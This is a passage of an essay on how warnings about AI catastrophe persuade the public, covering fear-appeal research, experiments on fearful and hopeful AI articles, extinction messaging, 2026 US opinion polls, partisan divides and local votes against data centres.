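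Witte places nuclear accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology among the risks that people dread and feel unable to control. AI catastrophe probably belongs with them. One of her examples of managing fear is the "angry protests" of people who live near a reactor. Anger is a distraction when a doctor is recommending sunscreen, but the organisers of a campaign on AI may want protest. In the British trial by Social Change Lab, people who felt angrier about AI were also more willing to act. Some reactions that Witte counts as failures may therefore help campaigners.

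### What the pooled studies found

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, mostly find that frightening messages work. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined more than 100 articles. According to the French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (2004), the strength of a fear message correlated at 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour, equivalent to differences of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. It correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.20, with defensive reactions such as denial and avoidance, so a frightening message can evidently persuade some people while putting others off.

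*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) analysed 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't. It was also 0.43 for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those they have to repeat, such as exercising. This is mildly encouraging for petitions, which people only have to sign once.

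In 21 comparisons, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, with a difference of −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Warning that AI could do serious harm might therefore work about as well as warning that it could kill everyone, but the interval is too wide to be confident of that.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated self-efficacy from response efficacy. They used 158 comparisons and looked only at intentions and behaviour.

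| Statement in the fear appeal | Effect with the statement | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| The listener can carry it out | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that the remedy works seems to help, while telling them that they can carry it out does not. For AI, this suggests explaining how safety tests would catch a dangerous system and spending less time on how easy it is to email a senator. However, the messages in these studies differed in other ways, and only one study varied the two statements separately. Most of the recommended actions were also things people could do by themselves, and confidence in one's own ability may matter more when the task is to influence a government.

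The effect may also depend on the topic. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment. Environmental messages resemble messages about AI policy, because one person's action does little to protect her unless many others act too. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for messages about the environment and society, but the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. The effect for AI is probably smaller than the overall averages suggest.

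Effects on behaviour are also less certain than effects on opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

Some researchers think these averages hide a serious problem. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only the six studies they found that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high but had no effect when it was low. Greater efficacy changed behaviour by 0.71 standard deviations, but only when the threat was high. They concluded that communicators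 should use threats only after a pilot study shows that their campaign raises efficacy.

Both sides agree that efficacy helps, but they disagree about how a frightening message affects people who see no way to avoid the threat. The invented figures below show three possibilities, as changes in the share of people who take the recommended action.

| | Threat only | Efficacy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
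| The effects add up | +3 points | +3 points | +6 points |
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | +6 points |
| Threat alone backfires | −3 points | 0 | +6 points |

All three predict the same result for a message that combines a threat with a believable remedy, so campaigners who can offer such a remedy needn't wait for researchers to settle the dispute. The dispute matters for warnings that offer no remedy. If the effects of threat and remedy are additive, such a warning is still worth sending, but if threat alone backfires, it does harm.

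Witte and Allen found no significant sign that threat and efficacy depend on each other, which fits the first row, but they warned against concluding much from this. Peters and colleagues' results fit the second row. Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the third, because fear appeals still worked on average without a statement about efficacy.

But people who hear a message without such a statement may already be confident about the remedy. A smoker knows that quitting would protect her lungs, even if the warning doesn't mention it. Much of the effect of 0.21 could come from people like her. Hardly anyone already knows how to prevent an AI catastrophe, so an AI warning with no remedy is probably more like the low-efficacy messages that Peters and colleagues examined. That makes their result worrying, although it comes from only six studies.

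Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at fear appeals that cast doubt on the recommended action, such as by saying that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. These still had an effect of 0.23 in the intended direction. Messages that described the action as difficult had an effect of 0.09, which could be due to chance. Neither kind clearly backfired, but both are much milder than telling people that nobody can stop AI.

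Even the results that favour fear appeals come mostly from comparing a frightening message with a milder one or with none. They can't show whether fear works better than a good message of another kind, such as an appeal to fairness.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

In 2023, a master's student at the University of Oxford tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe on 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article, while a control group read nothing. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it got out of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

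| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | Rose most with the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Rose with all three, with no significant difference among them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Rose most with the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | Rose slightly with the fearful and hopeful articles |

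The fearful article increased the share of readers who rated the risk of extinction as extremely high from 2% to 9%. The increase might have been larger if readers hadn't found the article less credible than the others.

Frightened readers were more in favour of regulation, but belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. Readers tended to find the hopeful article credible and to believe, after reading it, that regulation would work, which may be why it raised support at least as much as the fearful one. These results are roughly what one would expect from research on fear appeals.

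A pause may be different because readers who learn that researchers are making progress on safety have less reason to stop development, but they can still support an agency that would continue the work. The questionnaire also compared the proposed agency to the US agency that approves medicines, which may have reassured even the frightened readers that regulation can work.

The student called the work highly imperfect, citing too many outcomes, too few firm hypotheses and some difficulty choosing statistical tests. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, which is about the size of the gain Tannenbaum and colleagues found from efficacy statements. It could therefore have missed a useful difference between the hopeful and fearful articles in their effect on support for regulation.

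The experiment also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. The student tried to address this by asking readers which emotions they had felt. But people who already worry about AI are likely to feel more afraid while reading and to support a pause whatever they read. The same problem arises with belief that regulation works, since the articles didn't vary it separately from everything else. In the climate experiment with letters from the future, parents who felt more empathy supported climate policies more, yet raising empathy didn't raise support.

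All three articles were about large-scale catastrophe, so the experiment can't show whether fear for oneself works differently from fear for other people.

### A frightening message that people shared

In the 63-country climate experiment, a frightening message increased people's willingness to share a climate fact more than any other treatment did. But people who saw it did less of a harder task, a number search that paid for real trees.

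Fear may have made people want to tell others without giving them the patience or confidence for slower work. Tiredness could also explain the fall, as it could for the letter-writers. In either case, a campaign that chooses its AI videos by how often people share them could pick ones that make viewers less likely to do anything harder. Counting petition signatures or calls to politicians as well would be safer.

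### Fatalism, avoidance and resentment

Campaigners who see a warning fail need to know why, because different reactions call for different changes to the message.

| Reaction | What the listener might think | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "AI will never be able to do that." | Evidence that the danger is real |
| Avoidance | "I don't want to hear about it." | A shorter or calmer message |
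| Reactance (resistance to feeling pushed) | "They're trying to scare me into this." | Less pressure, or a different messenger |
| Fatalism | "It's coming whatever we do." | Evidence that action could work |

*Appeal to fear in health care* describes how Janis and Feshbach distinguished three responses to frightening messages in 1953: inattention, aggression towards the communicator, and defensive avoidance. Fatalism isn't on their list, perhaps because they were studying dental hygiene, which few people feel hopeless about. Unlike someone who ignores or avoids a warning about AI, a fatalist may have listened to it carefully and believed all of it.

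Witte treats reactance as a way of managing fear when efficacy is low, but people who have an effective remedy can also resent being lectured about it. One way to tell reactance from fatalism is to ask people what they think of the messenger. If a warning makes them fatalistic, they should still believe in the danger but become less willing to act. If it causes reactance, they should think worse of whoever sent it, and may believe in the danger less. The conservatives who rejected warnings from AI company leaders in Engagious' dial tests seem closer to reactance, since they found the catastrophe plausible when the script used a real incident instead.

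People can also react in several ways at once. Wahrman, in *The Immediate and Delayed Effects of Fear Appeals on Attitudes*, studied frightening messages in favour of community fallout shelters. These shelters resemble AI rules more than sunscreen does, because a person can't provide them alone. People resisted mainly by questioning whether the recommendations were sound, but many combined this with other objections. An AI study that only measures support for regulation would miss these differences.

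There is little evidence on fatalism about AI. In the Slingshot survey, some people who heard an executive's prediction of mass job losses felt resigned, but more were afraid or firmly opposed. In the dial tests, some liberals doubted that companies would obey new rules. Polls in which about 80% of voters want guardrails on AI show that most people still care, but these voters may also expect the guardrails to fail.

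None of this shows that warnings cause fatalism. Everyone in the Slingshot survey heard the same prediction, so there was no comparison group. No published experiment appears to have told a randomly chosen group that AI is inevitable, or measured hopelessness after a warning about extinction. The audience at the Harvard event raised its estimates of the danger, but that could have meant more determination, more despair, or some of each.

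Fatalism about AI can also have several sources, because a law helps only if enough people demand it, politicians pass it and it works. Suppose a listener puts the chance that enough people will join at 20%, the chance that Congress would then act at 50%, and the chance that the law would work at 50%. In her view, the whole effort has a 5% chance of success:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

Convincing her that the law is 90% likely to work raises this to only 9%, while convincing her that there is a 60% chance of enough people joining raises it to 15%. For a listener like her, the most useful fact may be how many other voters already want AI rules. Someone who expects companies to ignore the law needs to hear about inspections and penalties instead.

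An experiment could give everyone the same warning and then vary what follows. One group would read that companies will build dangerous AI whatever governments do. Another would read how governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and a third would read nothing more. If only the first group became less likely to sign a petition, but still believed in the danger as much as before, fatalism would be the likely reason.

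### Efficacy when the threat is to oneself or to others

A worker who fears for her own job can retrain instead of turning to politics. By Witte's standards, this is a good response because it addresses the danger, but it does not help a campaign for AI rules.

People can prevent extinction only by acting together, which suits a political campaign, but those who think joint action is hopeless have nothing else to try. Warnings about extinction should therefore need a believable remedy more than warnings about jobs do. This follows from the theory, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking people, after each kind of message, how much they think they could do.

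Witte's model also doesn't explain altruistic messages well, because it describes only threats to the listener. Under the model, a warning that only strangers are in danger should produce no response. Yet in Grant and Hofmann's hospital experiments, staff cleaned their hands more when a sign mentioned the risk to patients, but not when it mentioned the risk to themselves.

Two old experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data come closer to the question. Powell (1965), in *The effect of anxiety‐arousing messages*, varied whether the threat was to the listener, his family or the nation. Keller and Block (1996) varied whether a frightening message referred to the reader or to someone else. The table gives the effect of a more frightening message in each case, with confidence intervals estimated from the number of participants.

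| Experiment | Person at risk | Effect of stronger fear | Rough 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | The listener | −0.52 | −1.27 to 0.23 |
| Powell | His family | +0.84 | 0.07 to 1.61 |
| Powell | The nation | +0.01 | −0.79 to 0.81 |
| Keller and Block | The reader | −0.01 | −0.56 to 0.54 |
| Keller and Block | Someone else | +0.84 | 0.24 to 1.44 |

In Powell's experiment, more fear helped when the danger was to the listener's family, but not when it was to the listener or the nation. In Keller and Block's, it helped when the danger was to someone else, but not when it was to the reader. People may find it easier to take in bad news when it isn't about them. If that applies to AI, campaigners should be more careful about frightening people with the loss of their own jobs than with harm to their families.

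The figures don't show that altruistic messages were more persuasive overall, since a mild message about the listener could have beaten all the others. The samples were also small, with 24 to 28 men for each kind of threat in Powell's experiment. His result for threats to the nation is discouraging for warnings about humanity, which is even larger and more remote. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied whether fear appeals work better when they concern oneself or close others.

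A 1965 experiment by Hewgill and Miller suggests that fear for one's family can also make a message more persuasive when the remedy is collective. *The Use Of Fear Appeals* reports that 90 members of a parent-teacher group in Flint, Michigan, heard an interview in favour of community fallout shelters. The more frightening version contained 13 statements about injury or death to the listener's spouse and children. It persuaded people more than the milder version when the speaker was supposedly a professor of nuclear research. The level of fear made no difference when he was supposedly a schoolboy who had written a term paper. The effect of a frightening message about AI and the listener's children may likewise depend heavily on who delivers it.

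Researchers could test the role of efficacy directly with four warnings about losing a job to AI. Two would be about the listener's job and two about a stranger's, and one of each pair would explain why a particular law would prevent the loss. Everyone would then get a petition for that law and a link to a free training course. With about 650 people per version, or 2,600 in total, the experiment could detect whether the explanation helps one kind of warning more than the other by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain from efficacy statements in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data. If the explanation helps the warnings about strangers more, some altruistic messages may be failing because people who care about the victims can't see what to do.

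## Extinction warnings, polls and local votes in autumn 2026

Extinction messages do badly in tests against other themes, and they may leave listeners feeling powerless. A campaigner could reasonably decide never to mention extinction for these reasons, but some of the people most worried about AI think that would be a serious mistake.

### The case for saying it plainly

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and Nate Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. They think people who believe this should say so.

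Part of their case is that someone who expects AI to kill everyone but campaigns only about chatbots is hiding her main reason for campaigning, and that listeners who find out may stop trusting her. Soares added in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that listeners will treat the idea as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to see the danger as obvious and serious if she does.

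Gretta Duleba argued in MIRI's 2024 communications strategy that legislators usually compromise, which would leave a law meant to prevent extinction too weak. She thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only once they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. The laws that Yudkowsky and Soares want would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A voter worried about scams or her job has no reason to accept such a rule.

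An extinction message also appeals to both self-interest and altruism. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote about the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she won't get to grow up. He had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, began warning British parliamentarians plainly about extinction in late 2024, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a respectable result for a message many campaigners consider too extreme to use. But the politicians who agreed to a meeting may have been the most receptive, and nobody briefed a similar group with a milder message. Plain warnings can also win mild commitments, since the rules these politicians backed were much weaker than a shutdown.

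The main question is how much good a milder law would do. Suppose a campaign about jobs and children has a 40% chance of winning a law that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, while a campaign about extinction has a 5% chance of winning a treaty that lowers it by 20 points. On average, the first campaign lowers the risk by 0.4 points and the second by 1 point. If the milder law lowered the risk by 5 points instead, the first campaign would lower it by 2 points on average and would be the better choice.

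Nobody knows the real numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares think milder laws would barely help, so they would choose the plain warning even if it had little chance of success. Trippenbach and colleagues expect milder laws to lead to stronger ones, so on their view it looks better to start by talking about the familiar harms.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

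Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss as advertising because she had resigned from Anthropic and criticised it instead of presenting it as the safest developer. Hubinger still worked there and judged current models to be low-risk. That qualification was honest, but some listeners probably concluded from it that there was still time to act, and others that they needn't worry yet.

### What people told pollsters in September

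Several national polls followed. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one for Politico, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll. CBS News published the results of its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?*, and Quinnipiac University ran a new survey on AI.

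| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
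| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

Politico's 63% is made up of 26% who called the risk moderate, 20% who called it significant and 17% who thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Common Dreams described all three groups as afraid in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

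Quinnipiac's 73% is even harder to interpret, because someone who puts the risk at 1% may still be very concerned about such a terrible outcome. In a poll that asked only about likelihood, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said in late May and early June that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That poll came before the September warnings, but the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap than the summer's news does.

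In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly warn about the second danger, so their argument starts with the less common worry even though the public is frightened of AI.

The polls are more encouraging for them on policy. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late September survey in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed building superintelligent AI. Campaigners are probably wrong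 if they avoid asking for a slowdown because they think the public would find it absurd. This does not extend to a permanent shutdown, since CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

### Trends in repeated questions

Comparing results from different pollsters is a poor way to judge the warnings' effect, because the pollsters worded the question differently and only Pew let people say that they weren't sure. In February, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 16% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, 71% told YouGov that it was moving too fast, and in September 64% told AP-NORC the same. A reader might conclude from the February and September polls that the warnings had no effect, or from the May and September polls that they backfired.

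YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The early results come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a YouGov poll later that year, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
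| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

Concern fell for a year and a half after the first wave of extinction warnings. It has since risen, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 42% in 2023 and 61% in 2026, and among conservatives at 45% and 44%. Even if each poll had included only 400 liberals, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 7 points, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly real.

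Quinnipiac repeated a more personal question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%. In September, after the warnings, it was 53%.

This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measure of the warnings' effect, and it showed no change. It is a poor test, because someone can come to fear extinction without expecting AI to make her daily life worse. The result does at least suggest that the warnings didn't make people see AI as more harmful in their everyday lives.

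### Why the polls can't isolate the warnings

YouGov's comparison covers three years in which AI improved greatly and a new US president took office. Public opinion of AI was also worsening before September. Semafor reports polling by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

In the same weeks of September as Coxon's warning, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI development, journalists reported new details of the Hugging Face incident, and President Trump dismissed fears of extinction. Anyone who heard the warning had probably heard some of this other news too. People who follow AI news closely may also have been more worried to begin with, so comparing those who heard the warning with those who didn't wouldn't isolate its effect.

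A pollster who was already interviewing people when Coxon resigned could do better by comparing answers from the days just before and just after. The two groups would need to be similar, and no other big AI story could break during those days. The comparison would still measure the effect of all the news coverage, including critics' replies. Only a randomised experiment could show whether the threat to the listener or the threat to everyone else changed people's answers.

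### Hype and regulatory capture

Many Americans distrusted AI companies before September. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies were trying to replace human workers.

Perhaps surprisingly, about half of the people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction really believe it. Only 26% thought the leaders said it as marketing, to make their products seem more powerful or important. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because a person can think an executive is sincerely afraid of what he is building and trust him less for building it anyway. Suspicion of hype doesn't seem to be the main reason the public distrusts AI leaders, although commentators often accuse them of it.

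The accusation of "regulatory capture" is about the laws proposed to address AI risk. An industry captures its regulator when the rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. In December, *AI leaders beg* (Axios) reported that David Sacks had used the phrase about Amodei's November proposals for laws on frontier AI, which included compulsory risk assessments and outside testing.

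Sacks's objection has some merit. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on testing, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. Large companies can therefore gain from safety rules even though the rules cost them money too. But a rule that favours Anthropic can still prevent a catastrophe, and Sacks's objection has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Lawmakers could also limit large companies' advantage by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which start-ups seldom build.

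This criticism is harder to apply to Coxon than to Amodei, because Coxon left the company and criticised it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the public makes this distinction. An experiment could do so by attributing the same warning to different people, including an employee who has just resigned.

### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

A backlash would mean that people moved away from what those issuing the warnings asked for. YouGov's trend data show little sign of one among conservatives, who were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023. But the two sides now differ, and the size of the gap varies widely by question.

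| Question, September 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The first two rows are from the Politico poll, the third is from AP-NORC, and the last is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

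The idea of extinction probably isn't what put conservatives off. In 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement about it, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals. The messengers don't explain the change very well either. Conservatives in Engagious' dial tests were unconvinced by AI company leaders, but Altman and Amodei had also signed the 2023 statement.

In late 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026, with Donald Trump in office, attitudes had shifted along party lines. Democrats may worry more about a dangerous technology when they think the president won't control it, and Republicans who trust Trump may worry less. Trump has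 argued against slowing down because China might get ahead, while Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wants to "pump the brakes". Voters who know little about AI can take their opinion from whichever politician they prefer.

This explanation seems the most plausible, but it has problems. In October 2025, nine months into Trump's second term, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. That survey was small and could easily have missed a modest gap. A larger YouGov poll around the start of June 2026 found a small gap, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly.

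AP-NORC found a gap of about 25 points, but it asked a different question, so comparing the two polls can't show whether Republicans changed their minds over the summer, as Trump spoke out. YouGov could check by asking its own question again.

An experiment could also give everyone the same extinction warning but vary what they read about Trump. A random third would read that he opposes slowing AI down, another third that he is considering safety tests for advanced models, and the rest nothing about him. If Republicans' worry depended heavily on which version they read, campaigners would have more to gain from Republican allies than from rewriting the warning.

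### Whether the worry reached the ballot box

The clearest reason to doubt that it did is Jain's poll, in which only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

In those figures, people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to name it as a top issue. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, roughly 7% named AI (about 2 points out of 27). Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% did (4 points out of 73). Rounding could move these shares a little.

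The poll was taken three months before the September warnings and five months before the elections, so AI may have ranked higher by November. A few days before the vote, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could affect control of Congress. But a survey in which most voters oppose superintelligence can't show that they chose a candidate for that reason.

Worried voters also had no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who wants more protection for children and their privacy, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't expect Democrats to do a better job. She said of politicians in general, "You're all just sitting there." Frightening voters like her more won't change their votes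 unless a candidate offers something they believe in.

Jain thinks this could change quickly once people see the effects of AI in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls before 2022 didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer politically when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, because the loss of abortion rights was still hypothetical. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI important to voters. Waiting for a crisis would be harmful if the threat is job losses, and useless if the threat is extinction, unless a smaller disaster came first.

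Americans had become angrier about AI before September, and anger may matter more than worry for whether people act. Rutgers found that the share who were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In the British trial by Social Change Lab, angrier people were more willing to act.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November, many Americans voted on an issue connected to AI, the building of data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, most of which would restrict building in some way, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

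No town voted on a measure to prevent an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows how one would have done. The local votes therefore don't show that people act when AI threatens their own bills but ignore it when it threatens humanity. The towns also weren't typical, since a measure usually gets onto the ballot where people are already angry.

The votes also don't show whose interests voters had in mind. Higher bills and dirty air harm voters and their neighbours, and a resident with solar panels may vote no for the sake of people without them. Someone who fears extinction may oppose a data centre because it is the only part of the AI industry they can vote on.

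Self-interest should count for more in a town than in a national campaign. Suppose a data centre would cost each resident $2,000 in higher bills over ten years, the town has 5,000 other residents, and one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. A voter's expected saving from her own vote is $2,000 ÷ 1,000, or $2. If she cares a thousandth as much about each neighbour as about herself, her neighbours' expected savings are worth another $10 to her. That is five times her own stake, compared with 10,000 times in the earlier example of a national petition. So even if self-interest decided these local votes, it could still be a weak motive for supporting a federal law.

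In the next round of measures, campaigners could run a proper test by sending leaflets about "your electricity bill" to some randomly chosen precincts and leaflets about "your neighbours' electricity bills" to others, then comparing the official results.

Winning a local vote against a data centre may still do little about the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A company that loses in one town can build in the next, or it can meet the neighbours' demands by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, and then build where it first planned.
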